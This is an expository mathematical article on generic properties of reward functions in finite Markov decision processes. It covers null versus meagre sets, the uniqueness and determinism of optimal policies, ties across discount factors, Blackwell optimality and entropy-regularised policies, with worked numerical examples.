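# What Holds for Almost All Reward Functions in Finite Markov Decision Processes

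## What is a reward function in a finite MDP, and what can "almost all" mean?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The action earns a number, the reward, and moves the agent to a next state, possibly at random. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, concerns MDPs. A *finite* MDP has finitely many states and actions, so its reward function, which assigns a reward to each action in each state, is a finite list of real numbers.

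One can treat such a list as a point in space and ask what holds for almost all points. For example, one can ask whether a typical reward function has one best policy or several, and whether an observer can infer the reward from behaviour. Some researchers have used the answers in arguments about AI. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The paper counts "most" over the ways of rearranging a reward function among the states. This differs from both standard mathematical senses of "almost all", which are not equivalent to each other.

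### Policies, discounting and value

Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, define a finite MDP by its states, actions, reward function r, transition probabilities P and discount factor γ. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward ten steps away therefore counts for about 35% of its original value at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

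A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. It is deterministic if it never randomises. The value of a policy from a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

A two-state example is enough for most of what follows. The agent starts in a state called home, where it has two actions. It can stay, which earns x and keeps it at home, or leave, which earns z and moves it to a second state, away. Away has a single action, which earns y and keeps the agent there. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), staying at home forever is worth x/(1−γ), and leaving immediately is worth z + γy/(1−γ).

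With x = 1, z = 0 and y = 1.2, staying is worth 10 and leaving 10.8 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, staying is worth 2 and leaving 1.2. The optimal policy changes even though the reward function doesn't, so a claim about "the optimal policy of a reward function" is incomplete without the discount factor (and the transitions).

The agent may also randomise, leaving with probability μ at every step at home. Its value is then a weighted average of the two values above, with weight μ/(1−γ(1−μ)) on leaving. Dadashi and colleagues work through the case x = 0, z = 1, y = 0, where the value equals that weight. With a fair coin and γ = 0.9, the weight on leaving is about 0.91, much more than one half, because an agent that tosses the coin at every step soon leaves. They also prove the general result behind this example, the "line theorem". If a policy changes in one state only, its values move along a straight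 line segment, and policies that act deterministically in that state are at the two ends.

### Visit distributions

The sum of discounted rewards depends on both what the agent does and what it earns for it. A policy's visit distribution, which many papers call the occupancy measure, describes what the agent does separately from the rewards. For each state-action pair, it records the expected number of visits, with a visit at step t counted as γᵗ. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) also applies this definition to policies with memory, provided that the memory resets at the start of each trajectory.

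At γ = 0.9, starting from home, the example gives these visits:

| Policy | Stay | Leave | Away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Leave with probability ½ at each step | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 10 |

The value of a policy is the sum of each entry times the reward for that pair, which is the dot product of the visit distribution with the reward list (x, z, y). The first row gives 10x and the second gives z + 9y, as before.

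*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that the totals agree. At every step the agent is at exactly one state-action pair, so the probabilities for that step add up to 1, and the total is the sum of γᵗ over all steps, or 1/(1−γ). Some papers, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), multiply every entry by 1−γ so that the entries add up to 1. This rescales every value by the same positive factor, so it doesn't change any comparison between policies at a given γ.

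A list of non-negative numbers with the right total is a visit distribution only if it also satisfies a balance condition, which *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls discounted flow conservation. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. In the second row, the 9 visits to away equal 0.9 × (1 + 9). These conditions are linear, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the lists satisfying them form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid but usually in many more dimensions. Finding an optimal policy then means finding a point in this polytope whose dot product with the reward is highest.

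The visits in the table depend on the transitions, the discount factor, the starting state and the policy, but not on the reward. Once the first four are fixed, the value is a linear function of the reward. Most proofs about typical reward functions in a finite MDP start from this linearity.

### A reward function as a point

If an MDP has |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward function has |S| × |A| entries, so it is a point in a space with |S| × |A| dimensions. If some states have fewer actions, the space has one dimension per available state-action pair. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* uses this convention. The stay-or-leave example has three such pairs, so its reward functions fill three-dimensional space, with coordinates x, z and y.

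Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states alone, so their space of reward functions has |S| dimensions. In the example, this forces z = x, because the agent is at home whether it is about to stay or to leave. The state-only reward functions therefore form a plane inside the full three-dimensional space. On this plane, staying beats leaving exactly when x exceeds y, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the reversal in the numerical example above cannot happen.

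Limiting the size of the rewards has a milder effect than limiting them to a plane, which has zero volume in the whole space. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which restricts the space to a cube. The cube has positive volume and the same dimension as the whole space, so a subset of it has zero volume in the cube exactly when it has zero volume in the whole space.

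### Small in measure

Oxtoby's *Measure and Category* (1971) defines a null set on the line as a set that can be covered by a sequence of intervals with total length less than ε, for every ε > 0. In higher dimensions, boxes replace intervals and volume replaces length. A single point is null, and so is the union of countably many null sets, because we can cover the first with total length less than ε/2, the second with less than ε/4, and so on. A property holds for *almost all* reward functions if the exceptions form a null set.

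A probability distribution is absolutely continuous if it gives every null set probability zero. Any distribution with a density qualifies, such as one that draws each entry independently from a normal distribution, or one that is uniform over a cube. A distribution over whole-number rewards doesn't qualify, because there are only countably many lists of whole numbers, and a countable set is null. A distribution that always returns one particular reward function doesn't qualify either, because a single point is also a null set.

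The meaning of "almost all reward functions" doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of probability distribution, even though no uniform distribution exists over the whole infinite space of reward functions. A null set has probability zero under every absolutely continuous distribution, and it stays null if one shifts all the rewards or changes their units. Claims about *most* reward functions do depend on the distribution. In the example, the condition x > y has probability one half if the two rewards are independent draws from the same bell curve, but probability zero if x comes uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and y from the interval between 2 and 3, even though both distributions are absolutely continuous.

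### Small in category

The second notion depends only on which points lie near which, not on lengths or volumes. A set is nowhere dense if every ball contains a smaller ball that misses the set or, equivalently, if the closure of the set contains no open ball. Oxtoby describes such a set as "full of holes". A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a residual set is the complement of a meagre one. Older texts call meagre sets "sets of first category", René Baire's term of 1899, which is where the term "Baire category" comes from. A property is *generic* in this sense if it holds on a residual set.

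A finite union of nowhere dense sets is nowhere dense, but a countable union need not be. For example, each rational number on its own is nowhere dense on the line, but together the rationals come arbitrarily close to every point. By Baire's theorem, the complement of a meagre set is always dense, so a meagre set can never contain an interval or a ball. It follows that two contradictory properties cannot both be generic. They also cannot both hold almost everywhere. However, a property can be generic while its opposite holds almost everywhere.

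### How the two notions part

The construction uses only the rational numbers, which are countable and so can be listed in a sequence. For any small ε > 0, we centre an open interval of length ε/2 on the first rational, one of length ε/4 on the second, and so on, halving the length each time. Harvey Mudd College's *Rationals Dense but Sparse* illustrates this with a piece of string that covers all the rationals, however short it is. The union of the intervals is open because each interval is open, and dense because it contains every rational. Its total length is at most ε.

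If ε = 0.01, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of landing in this open dense set. The rest of the unit interval is closed and nowhere dense, and has length at least 0.99.

The reward functions whose x falls in one of the intervals likewise form an open dense set in the three-dimensional space, and a uniform draw from the unit cube lands in that set with probability at most 1%. So proving that a property holds on an open dense set of reward functions does not by itself give a lower bound on the property's probability.

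Oxtoby then repeats the construction with total lengths ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and keeps only the points that lie in all of the resulting open sets. These points form a null set, because the open sets containing them have arbitrarily small total length, and the set is also residual. The line therefore splits into this null set and its complement, which is negligible in category.

Sets that behave like this also come up in ordinary mathematics, and Hunt, Sauer and Yorke collect examples in *Prevalence*. One example is the family of circle maps that send x to x + ω + ε sin x, with ω as the parameter. For each ε strictly between 0 and 1, the values of ω that produce a stable periodic orbit form an open dense set, yet the total length of that set shrinks to zero as ε does. They recommend measure-theoretic notions for results about likelihood. That seems right for reward functions, since the question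 is nearly always what to expect of a reward that someone draws or picks.

When the exceptional set is closed, "null" is a stronger claim than "nowhere dense". Leinster (2010), in *The Difference between Measure Zero and Empty Interior*, points out that a null set cannot contain a ball, because a ball has positive volume. A closed null set is therefore nowhere dense. The converse fails even for closed and bounded sets, and his example is the "fat" Cantor set. It is built from the unit interval by repeatedly removing the middle of every remaining piece, taking a smaller fraction each time. If the fractions shrink fast enough, the remaining set has positive length but contains no interval.

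### Why hyperplanes cause no trouble

The exceptional sets in the simplest theorems about finite MDPs are hyperplanes, which are much simpler than a fat Cantor set. A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space containing it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space. It consists of the points r at which w·r = c, for some fixed non-zero vector w and number c. For MDPs, w is typically the difference between two visit distributions and c is zero, so the hyperplane contains the reward functions that give two policies the same value from some state.

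A hyperplane w·r = c is nowhere dense because it is closed and contains no ball. It is closed because a limit of points that satisfy the equation also satisfies it, and it contains no ball because a step of any length in the direction of w leaves it. It is also null. At least one coordinate of w is not zero, and if we fix all the other coordinates of r, exactly one value of the remaining coordinate solves the equation. Every line parallel to that axis therefore meets the hyperplane in a single point, which has zero length, and integrating over all such lines gives zero volume. Turner and colleagues prove the same result from the fact that a convex set with no interior has measure zero. They conclude that two different visit distributions give the same value with probability zero under any absolutely continuous distribution over reward functions.

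All three properties also hold for finite unions. The set of reward functions outside finitely many hyperplanes is open, dense and of full measure, and here the two notions of "almost all" agree. Because the set is open, a small enough change to the entries of any reward function in it does not produce an exception, which probability one alone would not guarantee.

It matters that there are only finitely many hyperplanes. The planes x = q for all rational q are still null and meagre together, but they are dense, so every reward function has some of them arbitrarily close to it. The planes x = c for *all* c between 0 and 1 fill a solid slab. A finite MDP at one fixed discount factor avoids both problems because it has finitely many deterministic policies. For example, ten states with four actions each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies and about 550 billion pairs to compare, but the resulting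 hyperplanes still have zero total volume.

Game theorists often use "generic" in a similarly tame sense. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) call payoffs generic if they lie outside a lower-dimensional semialgebraic set, which is a set described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Their proofs exclude several such sets, and they note that because there are finitely many, the remaining payoffs contain an open set whose complement is closed and lower-dimensional. The excluded sets may be curved, but they are still null and nowhere dense. This is much stronger than genericity in Baire's sense.

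### Three questions for any "almost all" theorem

The papers differ in what they vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* varies the reward. Turner and colleagues vary the reward and also treat the discount factor as a variable. Dadashi and colleagues fix the reward and vary the policy, so we can't learn about typical rewards from their polytope alone.

If a theorem fixes the discount factor γ, its null set of exceptions may depend on γ. The union of uncountably many null sets can be large, as in the slab example, so showing that a single reward function behaves well at every discount factor requires a further argument.

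Whether the exceptions are small also depends on the space of reward functions. In the stay-or-leave example, the reward functions with z = x form a null set among all reward functions, but they include every state-only reward function. A theorem about almost all points of the larger space could therefore fail at every point of the smaller one. Suppose that home had a second "stay" action with exactly the same effect as the first. Almost every reward function on state-action pairs would make one of the two better than the other, because each has its own reward, but under any state-only reward function they would be equally good.

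## Why does almost every reward function have exactly one optimal policy, and why is it deterministic?

The transitions and the discount factor γ are fixed here, and the reward function can be any list with one entry per state-action pair. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, and for almost every reward function, that policy is the only optimal one. The two claims have different proofs, and only the second has exceptions.

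### A deterministic optimum always exists

Let V\*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s once and acting optimally afterwards. Two equations connect them:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected V\* of the next state)

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over the actions a

Each equation depends on the other, but together they have exactly one solution. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows this with the standard argument. If we put two guesses for V\* into the first equation and then apply the second, the results differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Since γ is less than 1, repeating this step shrinks the difference towards zero.

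In the stay-or-leave example with γ = 0.9, x = 1, z = 0 and y = 1.2, leaving at once is worth 10.8, the most the agent can get from home. Staying for one step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 10.72, which is 0.08 less.

An agent loses value whenever it takes an action whose Q\* is below the maximum for that state, and otherwise loses nothing. So a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it puts all its probability on actions with the highest Q\*. Picking one such action in each state gives a deterministic optimal policy.

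Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that mixing two actions is optimal if and only if each of them is optimal on its own. A reward function with an optimal policy that randomises therefore has at least two deterministic optimal policies. So to prove uniqueness among all policies, we only need to compare the deterministic ones.

### A tie puts the reward on a hyperplane

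Suppose two different deterministic policies, π and ρ, are both optimal for a reward function r. They choose different actions in at least one state s. We compare their visit distributions when the agent starts in s.

Under π, the agent takes the action π(s) in s at step 0, so the entry for that state-action pair is at least 1. Under ρ, the agent never takes that action in s, so the same entry is 0. The difference w between the two visit distributions is therefore not zero. Both policies are optimal from s, so their values there are equal. Value is the dot product of visits and reward, so w·r = 0, and since w is not zero, the reward function r lies on a hyperplane through the origin.

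The vector w depends on the transitions, the discount factor and the two policies, but not on r. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and together they have zero volume. Every reward function outside them has exactly one optimal policy, which is deterministic.

The hyperplanes have zero total volume even if we use one for every pair of policies, but we can use fewer. If two actions tie for best in some state, we can switch between them there and an optimal policy stays optimal, so we only need to compare policies that differ in a single state. With ten states and four actions in each, that means about 15.7 million comparisons (10 × 6 × 4⁹) instead of 550 billion.

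In the stay-or-leave example at γ = 0.9, the visits for always staying minus those for leaving at once are (10, −1, −9), so the two policies tie when 10x = z + 9y. For a general discount factor, setting x/(1−γ) equal to z + γy/(1−γ) gives the tie plane

x = (1−γ)z + γy.

At γ = 0.9 the plane is x = 0.1z + 0.9y. With z = 0 and y = 1.2, the tie is at x = 1.08, where staying, leaving, and tossing a coin at every step are all worth 10.8. The agent should leave if x is any lower and stay if it is any higher. The plane tilts as γ changes, so the proof fixes γ first.

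Batra shows how to construct reward functions under which every action in every state is optimal. Each state is assigned any number v(s), and r(s, a) is set to v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state. For every action in s, the immediate reward plus the discounted expected v of the next state then equals v(s). With γ = 0.9, choosing 10.8 for home and 12 for away gives x = 1.08, z = 0 and y = 1.2, the tie found above. There is one free number per state, so these reward functions form a subspace with |S| dimensions. In the stay-or-leave example, that subspace is the whole tie plane. With ten states and four actions in each, it is a ten-dimensional subspace of a forty-dimensional space, so a complete tie is much rarer than a tie in one state.

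This proof varies the reward, and a policy's value is linear in the reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) instead fixes the reward and varies the environment. It proves that, under mild conditions and for rewards summed over finitely many steps, the optimal policy is unique outside a null set of environments. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the environments where policies tie need not lie on flat sets. That paper's proof uses the fact that a real analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a null set.

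### The best corner of a polytope

Suppose the agent has a positive chance of starting in each state. Then we can recover a policy from its visit distribution by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the total visits to that state. Different policies therefore correspond to different points in the polytope of visit distributions.

The corners of the polytope are the visit distributions of the deterministic policies. If a policy randomises between two actions in some state, changing only that probability moves its visit distribution along a straight segment, and the original distribution lies strictly between the ends. In the stay-or-leave example, tossing a fair coin at each step puts the agent ten elevenths of the way from always staying to leaving at once. A deterministic policy's visit distribution cannot lie between two others. It is zero for every action the policy doesn't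 take, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. Any two points that averaged to it would also be zero for those actions, so they would come from the same policy.

The reward function gives a direction in this space, and an optimal policy is a point of the polytope furthest in that direction. For most directions, the only furthest point is a corner. A whole edge can be furthest only if it is at right angles to the reward, which is the equation w·r = 0 again, with w pointing along the edge.

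Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, use the same geometric approach for the long-run reward per step. They assume that each policy leads to one long-run distribution over states, whatever the starting state. A linear function on a convex polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and they show that every corner comes from a deterministic policy. Every reward function therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, but this doesn't prove that the policy is unique, since the maximum may also extend along an edge.

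The polytope that Dadashi and colleagues study differs from the polytope of visit distributions. Each of its points is a list of values, one per state, for a fixed reward function. It may be non-convex and even cross itself. Changing the reward changes its shape, whereas the polytope of visit distributions stays the same and only the direction of optimization changes.

### The lemma of Turner and colleagues

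Turner and colleagues prove their version of the result for rewards on states. They show in Lemma E.7 that if x and x′ are distinct vectors with one entry per state, and r is drawn from an absolutely continuous distribution, then x·r = x′·r with probability zero. The reward vectors that produce such a tie form a hyperplane, which has measure zero because it is convex and has no interior.

A convex set in the plane with no interior has no area. If it contained three points not on one line, it would contain the whole triangle between them and so have an interior. It must therefore lie on a line. The same argument works in n dimensions with n + 1 points that don't all lie in one hyperplane. Convexity matters because a set such as the fat Cantor set can have no interior and still have positive measure. For a hyperplane, this argument is somewhat roundabout, because we already know that the set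 is flat.

Corollary E.8 extends the lemma to any finite set of vectors: for almost every r, exactly one vector in the set has the highest dot product with r. This follows because the lemma rules out a tie between any two of the vectors for almost every r, and there are only finitely many pairs. The vectors need not come from an MDP. Applied to the visit distributions of the deterministic policies from a state s, the corollary shows that almost every reward function has exactly one best visit distribution from s.

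That does not guarantee a single optimal policy, because when the visit distribution has one entry per state, two policies can visit the same states equally often and still take different actions. The proof for state-action rewards avoids this problem because its visit distribution has one entry for each state-action pair.

### The optimal policy survives small changes

If a reward function lies off the tie hyperplanes, its optimal policy's action in each state is strictly better than every other action. For a fixed policy, these comparisons are finitely many linear inequalities in the reward, so they all remain strict after a small enough change in the reward, and the policy remains the unique optimum. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of continuity argument elsewhere in their proofs.

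*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, shows that if no entry of the reward function changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1−γ). The gap between two actions' values can therefore shrink by at most 2δ/(1−γ). If the best action's value in every state exceeds the others by at least g, the optimal policy cannot change as long as δ is below (1−γ)g/2.

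In the stay-or-leave example with rewards (1, 0, 1.2) and γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.08, so the bound guarantees that leaving stays optimal for changes smaller than 0.004. The bound is conservative, since leaving stays optimal for any change smaller than 0.04 per entry. The worst case is to raise x to 1.04 and lower z to −0.04 and y to 1.16, which makes both policies worth 10.4.

Rewards on the tie plane have no such margin. At rewards (1.08, 0, 1.2), raising x by 0.001 makes it uniquely optimal to stay forever, and lowering x by 0.001 makes it uniquely optimal to leave at once, though the values change only slightly. Xu is mainly interested in these jumps in behaviour, which matter in practice if rewards often come close to a tie.

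A small change to the reward function can also break a tie in favour of any deterministic optimal policy. Batra proves this by adding a bonus ε > 0 to the reward for every action the chosen policy takes. Following the policy then earns ε more at every step, so its value rises by ε/(1−γ) from every state. Deviating for one step and then returning to the policy misses one bonus, so every other action becomes worse by exactly ε relative to the policy. If the policy was already optimal, it is now the only optimal policy, however small ε is.

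We can apply this to any deterministic policy by starting from the all-zero reward function, for which every policy is optimal. Adding a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes makes it the unique optimum, and it remains so for all reward functions close enough to that one. In the MDP with ten states and four actions, each of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies is therefore the unique optimum for a set of reward functions with positive volume. So we can't infer anything about which policy to expect from uniqueness alone. Arguments about power-seeking have to compare the sizes of these sets.

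Rewards on states are more restrictive here too. Turner gives an example with two states, each of which offers a choice between the same two destinations. No state-only reward function makes it uniquely optimal to choose one destination from the first state and the other from the second, because if one destination is more valuable, the agent should choose it from both.

### Where uniqueness fails

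#### Equivalent actions under state-only rewards

Any two actions in the same state with the same next-state probabilities, like the duplicated "stay" action, have equal value under every state-only reward function, so every such reward function is an exception.

Turner proves that, for each γ strictly between 0 and 1, almost every state-only reward function has unique optimal actions, except for ties between equivalent actions, which have the same next-state probabilities. The reward functions for which it is optimal to mix non-equivalent actions therefore form a null set.

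The reason is visible in the formula for a policy's values. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, the list of its values is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. The matrix is invertible, so as r runs over all state-only reward functions, V runs over all lists of values. Two actions a and b tie only if the expected V of the next state is the same after both. This puts V, and therefore r, on a hyperplane, unless a and b have the same next-state probabilities to begin with. (At γ = 0 the next state doesn't count, and all actions tie.)

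This exception mostly concerns how actions are labeled. An agent that switches between equivalent actions visits the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same rewards. The exception still matters to an observer who wants to predict the exact action, or to anyone who cares about a difference between the actions that the model leaves out.

#### States that the agent never reaches

The uniqueness proof starts the agent in a state where the two policies differ. If we judge policies only by their value from one fixed starting state, we may not be able to do this.

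Suppose away had a second action, "return", which earns u and takes the agent home. If x is the largest of the four rewards, an agent that starts at home should stay there forever, because staying earns the highest reward at every step. Its choice in away doesn't affect its value from home, so "stay at home, and remain if away" and "stay at home, and return if away" are both optimal from home. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, x is the largest with probability one quarter, so uniqueness fails with probability at least one quarter.

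Almost every reward function still has a unique best visit distribution from home, which determines the agent's actual behaviour but not its plans for states it never reaches. Requiring optimality from every state, or giving every state a positive chance of being the start, determines those plans too. The choice of definition therefore matters a lot for claims about what an agent would do if something unexpected moved it to another state.

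#### Partial observation

The agent in an MDP always knows the current state. Montúfar and colleagues also study agents that choose actions based only on their current sensor reading, which several states may share.

In the two-state case of one of their examples, states 1 and 2 look identical to the agent, and it has two actions, also called 1 and 2. An action that matches the state earns +1 and moves the agent to a random state. An action that doesn't match earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes action 1 eventually lands in state 2 and stays there, earning −1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is just as bad. An agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin matches the state half the time and earns 0 per step on average. A small change to the rewards doesn't close this gap, so the best policies of this kind must randomise for an open set of reward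 functions, which has positive measure.

Their second example is a maze in which two cells have the same surroundings. If the agent always takes the same direction there, it loops without reaching the rewarded cell, so it does better to choose between east and west at random. An agent with memory may work out from its earlier readings which cell it is in, and then it doesn't need to randomise.

A policy that depends only on the current reading must behave the same way in all states that share that reading. The policies that satisfy this restriction generally cover only a non-convex part of the polytope, and a linear function can have its maximum on that part far from any deterministic policy. Montúfar and colleagues prove that some optimal policy of this kind needs only limited randomness, and that the limit depends on how many readings are ambiguous, not on the reward.

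### Soft-optimal policies are always unique and usually random

The result that the optimal policy is deterministic also depends on the objective being linear. Many learning methods instead add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, or subtract a penalty when the policy departs from a reference policy. A policy that maximizes such an objective is called soft-optimal.

Take a single choice in which action a is worth q(a) and the reference policy takes it with probability π₀(a) > 0. The agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

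Σ p(a)q(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π₀(a)),

where β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from π₀, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. If π₀ is uniform, the penalty is the same as an entropy bonus with weight β, apart from a constant.

Now define

p\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(q(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(b) exp(q(b)/β) over all actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for q(a) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

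β log Z − β × (the KL divergence of p from p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second term is zero at p = p\* and negative everywhere else. So for every q, p\* is the only optimum, and it gives every action a positive probability.

For example, if two actions have rewards 1.0 and 0.9, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1, then the odds in favour of the better action are exp((1.0 − 0.9)/0.1) = e, or about 2.72 to 1. The agent therefore takes the better action about 73% of the time and the other about 27%.

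| Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| 73% | 0.973 | 0.011 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |

Always taking the better action scores lowest of the three. With β = 0.01, the odds would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the soft-optimal policy would be almost deterministic. If the two rewards were equal, the soft-optimal policy would take each action half the time at any β. Without the penalty, every mixture of the two actions would then be optimal.

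In an MDP with many steps, the same calculation applies in each state, with the long-run action values in place of q, and the value of the state becomes β log Z. Raising every action value by at most c raises β log Z by at most c, so the contraction argument for V\* still applies and the values are unique. Any policy other than the soft-optimal one loses β times a positive KL divergence whenever the agent reaches a state where the two policies differ.

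Xu proves that the optimal policy under an entropy bonus also varies continuously with the reward, even at ties. In the single choice above, raising the better option's reward from 1.0 to 1.01 raises the probability of choosing it from 73% to 75%. However, this policy earns less of the original reward than an optimal policy without the bonus. In experiments by Dadashi and colleagues, learning with an entropy bonus likewise converges to a policy that is neither deterministic nor optimal for the reward alone.

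The exception for equivalent actions also disappears. If a state-only reward function makes two actions equally good, the soft-optimal policy splits probability between them in the same proportions as the reference policy. The soft-optimal policy gives positive probability to every action that the reference policy does, so from a fixed start, its choices are undetermined only in states that the agent cannot reach under any policy.

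## Does uniqueness survive when the discount factor varies or approaches one?

The null set of exceptions in the uniqueness proof depends on γ, so the proof doesn't show that a typical reward function avoids ties at every γ between 0 and 1. In the stay-or-leave example, many reward functions produce a tie at some γ in that range.

### A third of reward functions tie somewhere

Staying and leaving tie when x = (1−γ)z + γy. If y and z differ, solving for γ gives

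γ = (x − z)/(y − z),

which is strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when x is strictly between z and y. With x = 1, z = 0 and y = 1.2, the tie is at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.833. The agent should stay if γ is lower and leave if it is higher.

If the three rewards are independent uniform draws, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so x is in the middle with probability one third.

| Order of the rewards | Optimal at low γ | Optimal near γ = 1 | Probability |
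|---|---|---|---|
| x is the largest | Stay | Stay | 1/3 |
| x is the smallest | Leave | Leave | 1/3 |
| z < x < y | Stay | Leave | 1/6 |
| y < x < z | Leave | Stay | 1/6 |

As γ rises from 0 towards 1, the tie plane rotates about the line x = y = z, from the plane x = z towards the plane x = y. Each plane has zero volume, but together they cover every reward function in the last two rows of the table. Those reward functions form an open set, which has positive measure and is not meagre.

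So the order of the quantifiers matters. For each fixed γ, almost every reward function has no tie, but the reward functions with a tie at some γ have positive measure. Drawing the rewards and γ independently from distributions with densities still gives a tie with probability zero. But drawing the rewards and then raising γ continuously from 0 to 1 produces a tie in a third of cases.

### Almost every reward function has finitely many ties

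Under a fixed deterministic policy, the state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ. Cramer's rule expresses each value as a ratio of two determinants, both polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from a given state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either at every γ or at only finitely many.

Suppose two policies take different actions, a and b, in state s. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so their values from s differ by r(s, a) − r(s, b). If this number isn't zero, the difference between their values is not identically zero in γ, and the two policies tie from s at only finitely many discount factors. There are finitely many states and pairs of deterministic policies, so if no two actions in the same state earn the same reward, such ties occur at only finitely many γ.

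The exceptions all lie on hyperplanes of the form r(s, a) = r(s, b). With ten states and four actions in each, there are only 60 such hyperplanes (10 × 6), so the exceptions have measure zero and are nowhere dense. Not every reward function on these hyperplanes is an exception. In the stay-or-leave example, if x = z but y is different, the only tie is at γ = 0.

The argument needs a small change for state-only rewards, because then all actions tie at γ = 0. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) restates a known result that, for every reward function, the range of γ splits into finitely many open intervals on each of which the set of optimal policies is constant. Each rational γ strictly between 0 and 1 has a null set of exceptional reward functions, and the union of these countably many sets is also null.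 For a reward function outside the union, only equivalent actions can tie at a rational γ. Since every interval contains a rational γ and the optimal policies don't change within an interval, non-equivalent actions can tie only at the finitely many endpoints.

The number of ties can still be large. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show that the values of two policies from a given state are equal at no more than 2|S| − 2 discount factors, unless they are equal at all of them. They also show that, for any list of discount factors with an even number of entries, there is an MDP with only two policies in which the optimal policy switches at each entry.

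In their construction, the agent chooses once, at the start, between two actions. The first earns 1 and then nothing. The second earns a fixed sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …. One can choose the rewards to make this polynomial equal 1 at any given points. For example, rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 make the two actions tie at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the optimal action changes at each. A small change to the rewards moves these four switches slightly but doesn't remove them, so in this MDP the set of reward functions with four switches has positive volume.

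### Blackwell's theorem

There are finitely many ties, so the optimal policy stops changing after the last one. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy, whatever its reward function. Blackwell optimality also provides a standard for problems that have no natural discount factor.

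Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof from the same facts about polynomials. For each pair of deterministic policies and each state, they take the largest γ below 1 at which the two policies have equal values, ignoring cases where the values are equal at every γ. The largest of these numbers, γ̄, is less than 1 because there are finitely many of them. Above γ̄, the difference between two policies' values at a state never changes sign, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor above γ̄ is optimal at all of them.

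Blackwell's theorem guarantees that every reward function has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal at every γ close enough to 1, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one. For almost every reward function, no two actions in the same state earn the same reward, and the earlier argument then shows that optimal actions tie at only finitely many discount factors. Two different policies can't both be Blackwell-optimal in that case, because they would tie at infinitely many discount factors. A randomised policy can't be Blackwell-optimal for the same reason, since the actions it mixes would have to tie. So almost every reward function has exactly one Blackwell-optimal policy, which is deterministic.

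In the stay-or-leave example, the exceptional set is even smaller than a plane. Some algebra gives

value of staying − value of leaving = (x − y)/(1−γ) + (y − z).

This is zero at every γ close to 1 only if x = y = z, so uniqueness fails only on that line, where every policy earns the same reward at every step.

#### Robust MDPs

The proof depends on having finitely many comparisons, each with finitely many zeros. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain, and a policy's value is its value under the worst probabilities in a given set. If that set is infinite, the value is a minimum over infinitely many ratios of polynomials, and that minimum may not be a ratio of polynomials.

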